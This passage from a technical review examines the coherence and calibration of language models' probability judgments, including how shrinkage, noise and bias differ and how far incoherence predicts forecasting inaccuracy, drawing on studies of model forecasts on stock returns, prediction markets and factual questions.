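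Even a small pull toward 0.7 would be enough. If the model moved each answer 5% of the way there, its probabilities for the four basic return ranges would sum to 1.09. A bettor who sold a quarter of a bet on each would then be certain to gain 0.0225, compared with an average profit of 0.0021 without a note. This is only a possible mechanism, because Andrews and Sarkar do not report which way the answers moved. It also could not explain the result for the note about coffee, which contains no number.

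Optimism differs because it could be coherent. A model could become more optimistic about the stock by raising the probabilities of gains and lowering those of losses to match, which would leave the profit unchanged. The increase in profit therefore suggests that the note influenced each answer separately.

Such an effect can count as bias or noise, depending on who measures it. A researcher who keeps the same note in every prompt will see a stable error. If many users each add a different remark, the same sensitivity would look like random variation, though it might not average out. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added random typos and other surface errors to texts and found that the models' verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as from biased to neutral.

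### Simulated agents that exchange probabilities

Some researchers simulate how opinions spread by having language models play people who tell each other their probabilities. In each round, an agent reads a claim, its own current probability and its neighbours' probabilities, then gives a new probability. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested whether the result changes when the claim is replaced with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. Both versions contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to 1.

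One experiment used 2,304 agent states from a running simulation with Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. Pairs of complementary answers summed to 1.18 on average, but the average fell to 0.89 when the prompt also included the official source about the claim. Shrinkage toward 0.5 would give a sum of 1 in both cases, and a fixed lean toward "yes" would keep the sum above 1 in both.

On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sum averaged 1.35 for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. The average for refuted claims was nearly coherent because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as the average absolute deviation of 0.29 shows.

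A controlled test with three small models separated this problem from the effects of negation and rewording. Each question had exactly two possible outcomes, both described without "not", such as a token being red or blue. Imel and Qi also measured how much the answers changed when they reworded a claim without changing its meaning. The deviation from 1 was two to ten times as large as that change for every model, with and without evidence. The Jev study lacked this comparison. The comparison is not quite even, however, because switching to the opposite claim also changes every probability in the prompt, while rewording leaves them unchanged.

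Averaging repeated answers removed very little of the inconsistency. The researchers collected 80 answers to each version of some questions at a temperature of 0.2. For Llama-3.2-3B with evidence, averaging reduced the mean deviation from 0.184 to 0.168. For each version, Qwen gave the same answer all 80 times. In the main test, 215 of its 288 pairs with evidence summed to exactly 1, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of cases.

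Bias from question wording can affect later answers when each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Imel and Qi ran pairs of simulations with eight agents each, one using the original claim and the other its opposite, with matching starting probabilities. The two simulations diverged for all three models, whereas they would have remained mirror images if wording had no effect. In runs with evidence, the average gap stayed between about 0.23 and 0.28 over five rounds for Qwen and grew for Llama and Gemma. When the researchers replaced the models with a rule that averaged an agent's probability with those of its neighbours, the two simulations matched to within rounding error.

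## What calibration data can and cannot separate

The tests so far compared a model's answers with one another. Once outcomes are known, a researcher can also compare the answers with what happened. But noise and bias can have the same effect on a calibration curve, or cancel each other out, so the curve alone may not show which is present.

### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, the researcher plots the share of events that happened against the average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

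*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The model gave 36 events a probability below 0.1, and 7 happened. It gave 20 events a probability of 0.9 or more, and only 14 happened. Its calibration curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal.

A straight line through the individual forecasts, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0, has the slope

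slope = covariance of answers and outcomes / variance of answers

Researchers usually read a slope below 1 as overconfidence, because the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 as underconfidence. Nel's published bins imply a slope of about 0.61 for Claude, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

### Random error can look like overconfidence

Psychologists once had conflicting results on how people judge probabilities. Studies that grouped judgments by the true probability found them conservative, or too close to the middle, while studies that grouped them by the stated probability found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994) and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to true judgments.

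Suppose a judge faces three equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 (log-odds of −2, 0 and 2). Random error raises or lowers the judge's log-odds by 1 with equal chance, so the judge answers 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 or 0.95.

The judge rates the events with a true probability of 0.88 at 0.95 half the time and at 0.73 otherwise. Its average answer is 0.84, so it looks conservative. But if we group events by the judge's answer, it looks overconfident, because only these events ever get 0.95, and they happen 88% of the time.

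The overconfidence arises because an extreme answer is more likely to contain an error that pushed it outward than one that pulled it inward. The conservatism depends on the errors averaging to zero in log-odds. If they averaged to zero in probability instead, the average answer for each kind of event would be correct, but the judge would still look overconfident when events were grouped by its answers.

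Overconfidence can also be greater than random error alone would produce. Budescu and colleagues (1997) developed a method for checking this, and in a new study the overconfidence was clearly greater. Harvey (1997) objected that "overconfidence" in the random-error account means something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. If forecasts of 0.95 are right only 88% of the time, they mislead anyone relying on them, whatever the cause.

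### How a biased judge can look calibrated

Suppose that a judge's underlying probabilities are correct, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of V, and that all errors arise in answering. The average answer is a + bθ, as before, and the noise has a variance of s². The calibration slope is then

slope = bV / (b²V + s²)

Noise adds variance to the answers but no covariance with outcomes, so it lowers the slope. Shrinkage reduces the variance more than the covariance, so it raises the slope. Three judges compare as follows when V = 0.04.

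| Judge | b | Noise variance | Slope, single answers | Slope, averages of 25 | Average Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Shrinkage only | 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.0064 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.1 |

The third judge looks perfectly calibrated, yet shrinks every answer toward 0.5 with d = 0.1 and violates Z3 by 0.1 on average. Noise and shrinkage cancel in the slope whenever s² equals b(1 − b)V. Averaging repeated answers removes the noise but leaves the shrinkage, so the judge then looks underconfident.

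But if the first judge's errors were fixed for each question and unrelated to the truth, the slope would stay at 0.80 however often the researcher asked.

Claude's slope of 0.61 is similarly ambiguous. If its underlying probabilities are correct, either unbiased noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 or a noiseless tendency to exaggerate, with b = 1.65, would explain the slope. Nel's results cannot distinguish the two because they contain only one answer per question.

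### The bias, information and noise model

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a more detailed way to analyse forecasts and outcomes. In its example, a forecaster estimates the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. If the forecaster sees the first toss, the estimate is 0 or 0.5, and this variation is information because it is related to the outcome. If the forecaster mistakenly relies on an unrelated toss, the estimates vary in the same way, but the variation is noise. If the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin favours heads, the estimates are too high on average, which is bias.

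The full model gives each event a hidden score, Z*, and the event happens if the score is positive. The score has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The forecaster sees only an imperfect version, Z, which differs in three ways:

- bias (μ) is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*
- information (γ) is the covariance of Z with Z*, from 0 to 1
- noise (δ) is the variance of Z minus that covariance

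The forecaster states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a normal score into a probability. A statistical program uses many forecasts and outcomes to estimate all three quantities for two groups of forecasters, then calculates how much each quantity contributes to the difference between the groups' Brier scores. The contributions depend on the order in which the quantities change, so the method averages over all six orders.

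The model assumes that the hidden scores are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that questions are independent, with the same expected bias, information and noise. It also requires forecasters to be unaware of their own bias and noise because, as Satopää and colleagues show, if forecasters corrected for their noise, their forecasts would have the same distribution as those of less informed forecasters with no noise.

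For example, in the table, the answers of the judge with both faults have a variance of 0.032 and the same covariance with outcomes. By the reasoning of the coin example, this judge would have no noise and would only lack some information. The Bayesian sampler, which shrinks its answers because small samples are unreliable, violates the same assumption. The method can therefore misclassify the kind of shrinkage that the identities detect.

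The model's terms also differ from those of the coherence tests. Its noise includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, even an error that is identical on every repeat. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence and underconfidence as noise, and use "bias" only for a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Shrinkage can add to that bias, depending on how many of the events happen. With d = 0.1, it raises the average answer by 0.04 if 30% of them happen, but leaves it unchanged if half do.

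They applied the model to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table compares untrained individuals with superforecasters, the top 2% from the previous year, who worked in teams.

| Measure | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Contribution to improvement, as share of individuals' Brier score |
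|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Lower noise contributed most to the improvement in people's forecasts. Even training meant to reduce their biases worked mostly by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the method could count poor model fit as noise, although it recovered the right values in most of their simulations. A related paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

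### Noise and bias in a language model's forecasts

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the same model to GPT-OSS-120B. They trained five versions of it on 7,076 resolved news questions, rewarding each version with a different proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their true belief. They then asked the original model and the five trained versions each of 965 new questions five times, at a temperature of 1.

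Random variation between repeated answers made the original model's forecasts less accurate but explained little of its miscalibration. Taking the median of the five answers to each question lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, but the expected calibration error only from 0.110 to 0.107. If the answers to each question were normally distributed, the improvement in the Brier score implies that their standard deviation was about 0.1.

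Training reduced the calibration error to between 0.043 and 0.095, depending on the reward. Lower bias made the largest estimated contribution to the gain in all five versions, equal to 3.7% to 6.6% of the original Brier score. Information contributed 1.3% to 3.7%. Lower noise contributed up to 2.6%, but in two versions noise increased and offset part of the gain. In the human tournament, by contrast, noise mattered most. But both analyses explain differences between groups, so neither shows how much of GPT-OSS-120B's original error was noise.

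The version trained with the logarithmic score had the clearest reduction in noise, at 2.6%. The reduction fell to 1.3% when Turtel and colleagues compared medians of five answers instead. Some of it was therefore probably in repeat noise, and some in errors that repeats share.

The bias could have come from a lean toward "yes" or from shrinkage toward 50%. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so either would make the average forecast too high, and training did shift the forecasts toward lower probabilities. Asking each question in reverse as well, and checking whether the two probabilities sum to 1, would help to distinguish them.

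Each of the five trained versions came from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the runs for two of the rewards, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, with three random seeds. The differences in overall accuracy were unstable, but the logarithmic version again had less bias and noise, and the Brier version again had more information.

### Other studies of forecasts

Nel reported that all five models tested on the Kalshi questions were overconfident, and that GPT-5.2 was the worst, with a calibration error of 0.395 compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes", but the published results suggest that four of the models often gave a number that meant something else. If the models had followed the prompt, a number above 0.5 would normally accompany a "yes". The table compares the accuracy of the written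 answers with the accuracy we get by counting each number above 0.5 as a "yes".

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy implied by the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 gave a number below 0.5 only once in 300 questions. If it had expected the other 299 events to happen, its written answers would have been right about 40% of the time, because only 40% of the events happened. They were right 65% of the time, so it must often have written "no" and then reported its confidence in that "no". It was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80%, but the calibration error of 0.395 comes mostly from a misunderstanding of which probability to report. Claude's curve is the only one of the five that we can read roughly as a measure of calibration.

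Two studies from July 2026 tested forecasts of football matches. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the calibration curves for the average forecast of seven model versions broadly followed the diagonal, with no consistent bias. Averaging raises the slope by reducing any noise the versions do not share, so a calibrated average could come from overconfident individual models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models individually over 104 matches. The models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

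Some errors are too large for either shrinkage or unbiased noise to explain. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of proving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it proved only 9, or 10%. Shrinkage toward 0.5 cannot raise an average of 0.10 above 0.5, and unbiased noise would not change the average. However, the model chose the problems itself. Choosing the most promising problems tends to favour those whose estimates are too high by chance, so noise could have contributed to the gap. The estimates still contained information, because when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

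### Factual questions and known probabilities

On factual questions, researchers usually define overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on two of the easier sets. These models are now old, and calibration may have changed since. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses 200 private multiple-choice questions, found that larger models and longer reasoning generally improve calibration, but newer models are not always better calibrated.

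Even unbiased noise can raise this measure of overconfidence. On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and used the highest as the model's confidence. Suppose two options are equally likely to be correct, but random error makes a model give 0.6 to one of them, chosen at random, and 0.4 to the other. Its confidence is always 0.6, but the option it favors is correct only half the time.

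One of their tests, LifeEval, avoids this problem because US life tables give the true probabilities. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability averaged 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. They defined difficulty as one minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. If a model's average confidence is a + bθ and its guesses are close to the best ones, this slope is 1 − b. It averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others, which implies b of about 0.83 and 0.27. The reasoning models' confidence was pulled toward roughly 0.5, as symmetric shrinkage predicts, but the other models' confidence was pulled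 toward roughly 0.75.

This analysis groups answers by the true probability, so noise that averages to zero cannot lower b. Noise in log-odds can lower it, and a moderate amount could explain a b of 0.83. For noise to explain a b of 0.27, a model would have to give an event with a true probability of 0.88 an answer of about 0.2 half the time and above 0.99 the other half. The weaker models' confidence must therefore have been insensitive to difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3's coefficient of 0.996 implies almost no sensitivity. Each model answered each LifeEval question only once, so how much its answers would vary across repeats is unknown.

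### What identities and outcomes each add

An identity can reveal an average error before anyone knows what happened. Outcomes always satisfy Z3, so subtracting them from the answers leaves its average unchanged, which gives

average Z3 = average error on "A" + average error on "only B" − average error on "A or B"

For the cloudy and cold pair with d = 0.1, the three average errors are −0.02, +0.08 and −0.04, so the average Z3 is 0.10. That value alone proves that the answers to at least one of the three forms are off by at least 0.033 on average.

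A judge whose answers were right on average for each form would therefore satisfy the identity on average. The shrinking judge with a slope of 1 looks calibrated only when a researcher pools the forms or tests a form whose events happen about half the time. Li and colleagues point out that good calibration on one form of question does not show that answers to different forms agree.

Outcomes alone can make a biased forecaster look skilled. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that the simplest prompt gave the best forecasts, but that prompt produced low probabilities and most of the events did not happen. Its probabilities for each event and the reverse of that event added up to well below 1. The apparent skill came at least partly from a bias toward low probabilities, which would have hurt the score on a set where most events happened.

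Outcomes are needed to detect the opposite problem, where answers are consistent with one another but inaccurate. Matta and colleagues compared Qwen's stated confidence with the share of sampled answers. Stated confidence violated their ordering rule in only 4.9% of cases, compared with 31.0% for the sampled shares, mainly because it was almost always close to 1. But its root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778, versus 0.251 for the shares.

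Outcomes can also show whether the underlying probabilities are miscalibrated. Suppose we had found from identities that Claude's answers on the Kalshi questions shrink with b = 0.8, and from repeats that their noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Removing the noise would raise the calibration slope from 0.61 to 0.63, and then undoing the shrinkage would lower it to 0.50. The recovered probabilities would be coherent on average, but even more overconfident than the answers.

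## How far incoherence predicts inaccuracy

Claude's Kalshi forecasts illustrate that greater coherence does not guarantee greater accuracy. However, if a set of probabilities is incoherent, anyone can find a flaw in its accuracy before the outcome is known.

### The dominance theorem

De Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the same result for every proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a forecast never makes the score jump. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) found the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

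The system gave a probability of 0.7 to the statement that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 to the statement that it does not. These add up to 1.3, so subtracting 0.15 from each makes them coherent.

| What is true | Squared error of 0.7 and 0.6 | Squared error of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the claim | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| It does not | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

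The coherent pair's total squared error is lower by 0.045 in both cases. If we plot each pair of answers as a point, the two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the answers to the outcome. The nearest coherent point to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), and the segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either outcome is therefore larger from the original answers than from the coherent pair, and the difference is the segment's squared length, 0.045.

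With more events, the coherent sets of probabilities form a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that replacing an incoherent set with the nearest coherent one reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance between them.

Other proper scoring rules need their own measure of distance. Under the logarithmic score, the best replacement is about 0.555 and 0.445, which also scores better in both cases. The theorem does not cover absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Under absolute error, both pairs in the table score 0.9 if the evidence supports the claim and 1.1 if it does not.

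### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem compares an incoherent set with one particular coherent set, so it does not imply that coherent judges are more accurate than incoherent ones. A judge who answers 0.2 and 0.8 is coherent, but if the evidence supports the claim, that judge's total squared error is 1.28, compared with 0.45 for the incoherent pair. Predd and colleagues prove in the other half of the theorem that no coherent set does at least as well as a different coherent set in every outcome, so coherence alone cannot show which of two coherent judges is more accurate.

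Accuracy also depends on how a judge becomes coherent. Lowering 0.7 to 0.4 would make the original pair coherent, but would raise the squared error from 0.45 to 0.72 if the evidence supports the claim. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) finds that only some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. For squared error, one of them is moving straight toward the nearest coherent set.

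Even then, the guarantee covers only the total error. If the true probability that the evidence supports the claim is 0.7, the first answer was right, and changing it to 0.55 raises its expected squared error by 0.0225. The total still improves because the other answer should have been 0.3, and its expected squared error falls by 0.0675. But someone who needed only the first answer would be worse off.

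This may explain a result from Paleka and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o-mini a forecasting question along with related ones, adjusted the answers to agree with one another, and kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reduce incoherence in GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Having a language model adjust them without training for the task worsened it by 4.0%. Both methods removed every coherence violation. The most accurate forecasts came from a model trained to reconcile them, which improved the score by 9.3% but left 14% to 17% of the original violations in place.

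### Larger conflicts accompany larger errors

Within a single model, incoherence is a useful warning of inaccuracy. Potash knew the correct probability for every item and so could compare each model's error with its residual, the gap in log-odds between its direct answer and the value calculated from its other answers. The table covers 130 residuals per model and gives average errors in log-odds.

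| Model | Rank correlation, residual size and error | Direct answer's error, residual up to 0.1 | Direct answer's error, residual above 0.5 | Calculated value's error, residual above 0.5 | Residuals above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 20 |
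| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 32 |

Direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the residual was large as when it was small. Potash points out that part of this is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. If their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.45 between the size of the residual and the size of the error.

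For the more coherent models, however, arithmetic explains much less of the correlation, because the two estimates share most of their error. Claude Opus 5.5's direct answers were wrong by 0.38 on average, but its residuals averaged only 0.12. With that much shared error, the correlation would have been close to zero if all items had been equally hard. Most of the observed 0.50 must therefore come from harder items producing both larger residuals and larger errors.

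Some of those differences are visible in the prompt. The direct answer's error, averaged over all the models, was 0.69 for items that used words such as "usually" and 0.09 for items that gave every probability as a number. The worded items also tended to have larger residuals. A user could often have guessed from the wording which answers were less reliable, without checking coherence. Part of the error on worded items comes from how a model translates "usually" into a number, which is a matter of interpretation.

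A large residual does not show which estimate to distrust. In cases with large residuals, the calculated value was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

A conflict between a model's answers can expose an error, as it did in one case with DeepSeek. A table listed 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and the question asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. Most of those batteries came from the older line, where slowly charged batteries kept their capacity more often, so this share was too high. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were correct and combined to the right value, 0.605.

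A model can have small residuals and still be inaccurate. When the two estimates agreed to within 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 0.5.

### More coherent models tend to be more accurate

Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Average profit varied about a hundredfold, whereas Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in profit, but only 32 had one in Brier score.

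Daily stock returns are hard to predict, which explains much of the narrow range of Brier scores. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always gave each of the 14 events its long-run frequency as a probability would score about 0.205. Most of each model's Brier score therefore came from randomness that no forecaster could remove.

The dominance theorem accounts for little of the correlation. The least coherent model had an average profit of 0.199, so making its 14 answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 0.2. The theorem guarantees that this would improve its Brier score by at least 0.003, a small part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. The correlation more likely arises because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate.

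Potash's seven models show a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between average residual and average error. In one exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41.

How well incoherence predicts inaccuracy also depends on which identity is checked. Paleka and colleagues tested older models on two sets of forecasting questions and measured violations in two ways, which gave four correlations with the Brier score for each check. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The middle column shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 0.5 to every question.

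| Check | Does 0.5 for everything pass? | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A∧B) | No | 0.69, 0.92 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.69, 0.78 |
| Z3 | No | 0.20, 0.77 |
| "And" within its possible limits | Yes | 0.54, 0.72 |
| No event likelier than one it implies | Yes | 0.21, 0.52 |
| Same answer to a reworded question | Yes | 0.13, 0.61 |
| Law of total probability | Yes | −0.11, 0.77 |
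| Complementarity | Yes | −0.36, 0.67 |
| Z1 | Yes | 0.02, 0.25 |
| "Or" within its possible limits | Yes | −0.31, 0.24 |

The three checks that detect a forecaster who always answers 0.5 were among the four with the highest average correlations. Weaker forecasters hedging toward 0.5 could explain this, because the other checks can't detect hedging. The individual correlations are imprecise, though, because there were so few forecasters.

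The combined results of all ten consistency checks correlated with the models' Brier scores at 0.49 to 0.85. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two question sets. Consistency was therefore at least as good a guide to forecasting accuracy as the general-knowledge test.

### Coherence and accuracy in people

In Potash's study, the same direct answer determined both the residual and the error. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) avoided this overlap in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* by measuring coherence on one group of questions and accuracy on another.

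In one study, 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts estimated how often certain three-card combinations would occur in 1,000 deals. Each group of questions covered three exclusive possibilities, such as cards of one, two or three suits, so the answers should have added up to 1,000. Participants also answered matching questions about coloured balls in an urn.

Expert poker players were more coherent and more accurate than novices and occasional players. Within each group, more coherent people also tended to be more accurate. The researchers calculated 30 correlations per group, each using different questions to measure coherence and accuracy. Of these, 25 were reliably positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and none were reliably negative. Accounting for recent poker experience barely changed the correlations.

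Several earlier studies had found no link between incoherence and inaccuracy. One asked 125 economists about prostate cancer. Zhu and colleagues simulated that study with the Bayesian sampler and found a true correlation of only 0.09, which the study had a 21% chance of detecting. A study of snooker forecasts had found a link, but on two of its three measures of coherence, even random answers would have produced a positive correlation.

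The researchers attribute this to differences in how many cases people remember or imagine. The next table shows what their explanation predicts for three equally likely outcomes, with fresh cases for each question. Judges who shrink their answers use a β of 1.

| Cases per question | Shrinkage | Expected squared error of each answer | Average sum of the three answers | Average distance of the sum from 1 |
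|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | β = 1 | 0.037 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | None | 0.022 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | β = 1 | 0.016 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

Among judges who shrink equally, those with more cases are both more accurate and more coherent. But for a given number of cases, shrinkage lowers the squared error while moving the average sum away from 1. A researcher who compared judges by their average sums would conclude that the less coherent ones were more accurate. If the researcher instead averaged each sum's distance from 1, the more accurate judges would appear more coherent, because shrinkage also makes the sums vary less. So whether coherence appears to predict accuracy can depend on how a researcher treats noise.

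If the judge uses the same cases for every question, shrinkage makes coherence worse on both measures. In the coconut example that Zhu and colleagues used in *The Bayesian Sampler*, a judge who remembers one successful throw and does not shrink gives probabilities of 1 for a hit, 1 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 0 for a hit that does not. These answers are coherent but overconfident. With β = 1 they become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are more sensible, but the last two no longer sum to the first.

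Knowledge can also improve accuracy without affecting coherence. If experts' underlying probabilities are closer to the truth but they consider no more cases than novices, their answers will be more accurate than novices' answers but about as incoherent.

### Coherent answers that are uninformative or wrong

A model could give a probability of 1/3 to each of an item's three possible labels and 2/3 to each statement that a label is wrong. These answers would satisfy every identity and be perfectly calibrated over many items, but they would not help identify the right label.

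Training for coherence can leave a model coherent but inaccurate. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions and to avoid probabilities that a bettor could exploit. The median incoherence between claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on questions that required a chain of reasoning fell to chance. Some failed models assigned 0.5 to every claim, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. Adding a penalty for squared error on claims with known answers prevented this collapse in eight of ten further runs.

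Extreme confidence can also make an untrained model look coherent. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in a larger Qwen model when every question had the same format, but most of the model's answers were close to 0 or 1. Assigning a probability of 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation satisfies complementarity whether or not the claim is true. When the questions came in both Russian and English, some of the confident answers conflicted. For 13% of claims, a bettor could have locked in a profit of more than 0.25 per unit staked.

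Measuring incoherence also doesn't reveal whether a model has memorised outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar note that the training data for some of their models may include text written after the stock returns in the test. A model that had memorised a return, correctly or not, would assign probability 1 to every range containing it and 0 to the others, leaving no arbitrage profit.

Coherence tests also can't detect errors that affect all related answers consistently. Suppose a model overestimates how often careful newspapers are right, and uses the same mistaken figure whenever it judges whether the textile plant will close. Its direct answer and the value calculated from its other answers will agree, and both will be wrong. Much of the error in the most coherent models may be of this kind. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average residual of only 0.08 in Potash's test, but its direct answers differed from the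 correct probabilities by an average of 0.34.

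## What each account implies for using model forecasts

How to handle conflicting probabilities depends on what caused the conflict. Averaging reduces unbiased noise, a formula can correct shrinkage that affects all the answers in the same way, and asking the question in another form can cancel a lean toward "yes" or "no". If the errors differ from item to item, no fixed correction helps, and the user has to reconcile the answers or treat the forecast as unreliable.

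### Averaging repeated answers

If a model's answers vary around the right values, averaging five independent answers removes 80% of the variance and averaging ten removes 90%, so the first few answers provide most of the benefit. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a system whose agents each search the news separately and give a probability. On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. On a larger set of prediction-market questions, the score improved sharply up to five forecasts and only slightly beyond that.

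Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. That gain implies that repeated forecasts of the same event had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Averaging also reduced squared violations of complementarity by 76%, but it reduced squared violations on partitions with three or more options by only 21%. Since averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the part due to noise, noise accounted for about 85% of the complementarity violations and 24% of the partition violations. A user who checked only complementarity would have thought averaging had nearly solved the problem.

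Shrinkage toward 0.5 would produce this contrast, because it keeps the probabilities of an event and its complement summing to 1 but pushes the sum over a partition of three or more outcomes above 1. Judging each option separately would also produce it. Because the violations are squared, they do not show whether the sums were too high or too low.

These calculations assume independent repeats. If the errors of any two repeats have a correlation of ρ, then K answers are worth only

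K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8, and no number of answers is worth more than 2. Repeats as nearly identical as GPT-OSS-120B's on the stock questions add almost nothing. Different wordings or separate searches are more useful there, because they give the errors a chance to differ.

The type of noise also affects whether to average the probabilities or their log-odds. In the earlier example where noise in log-odds turned 0.90 into either 0.96 or 0.77, the plain mean is 0.86, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.90. Averaging log-odds fails if any answer is exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite.

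### When undoing shrinkage pays

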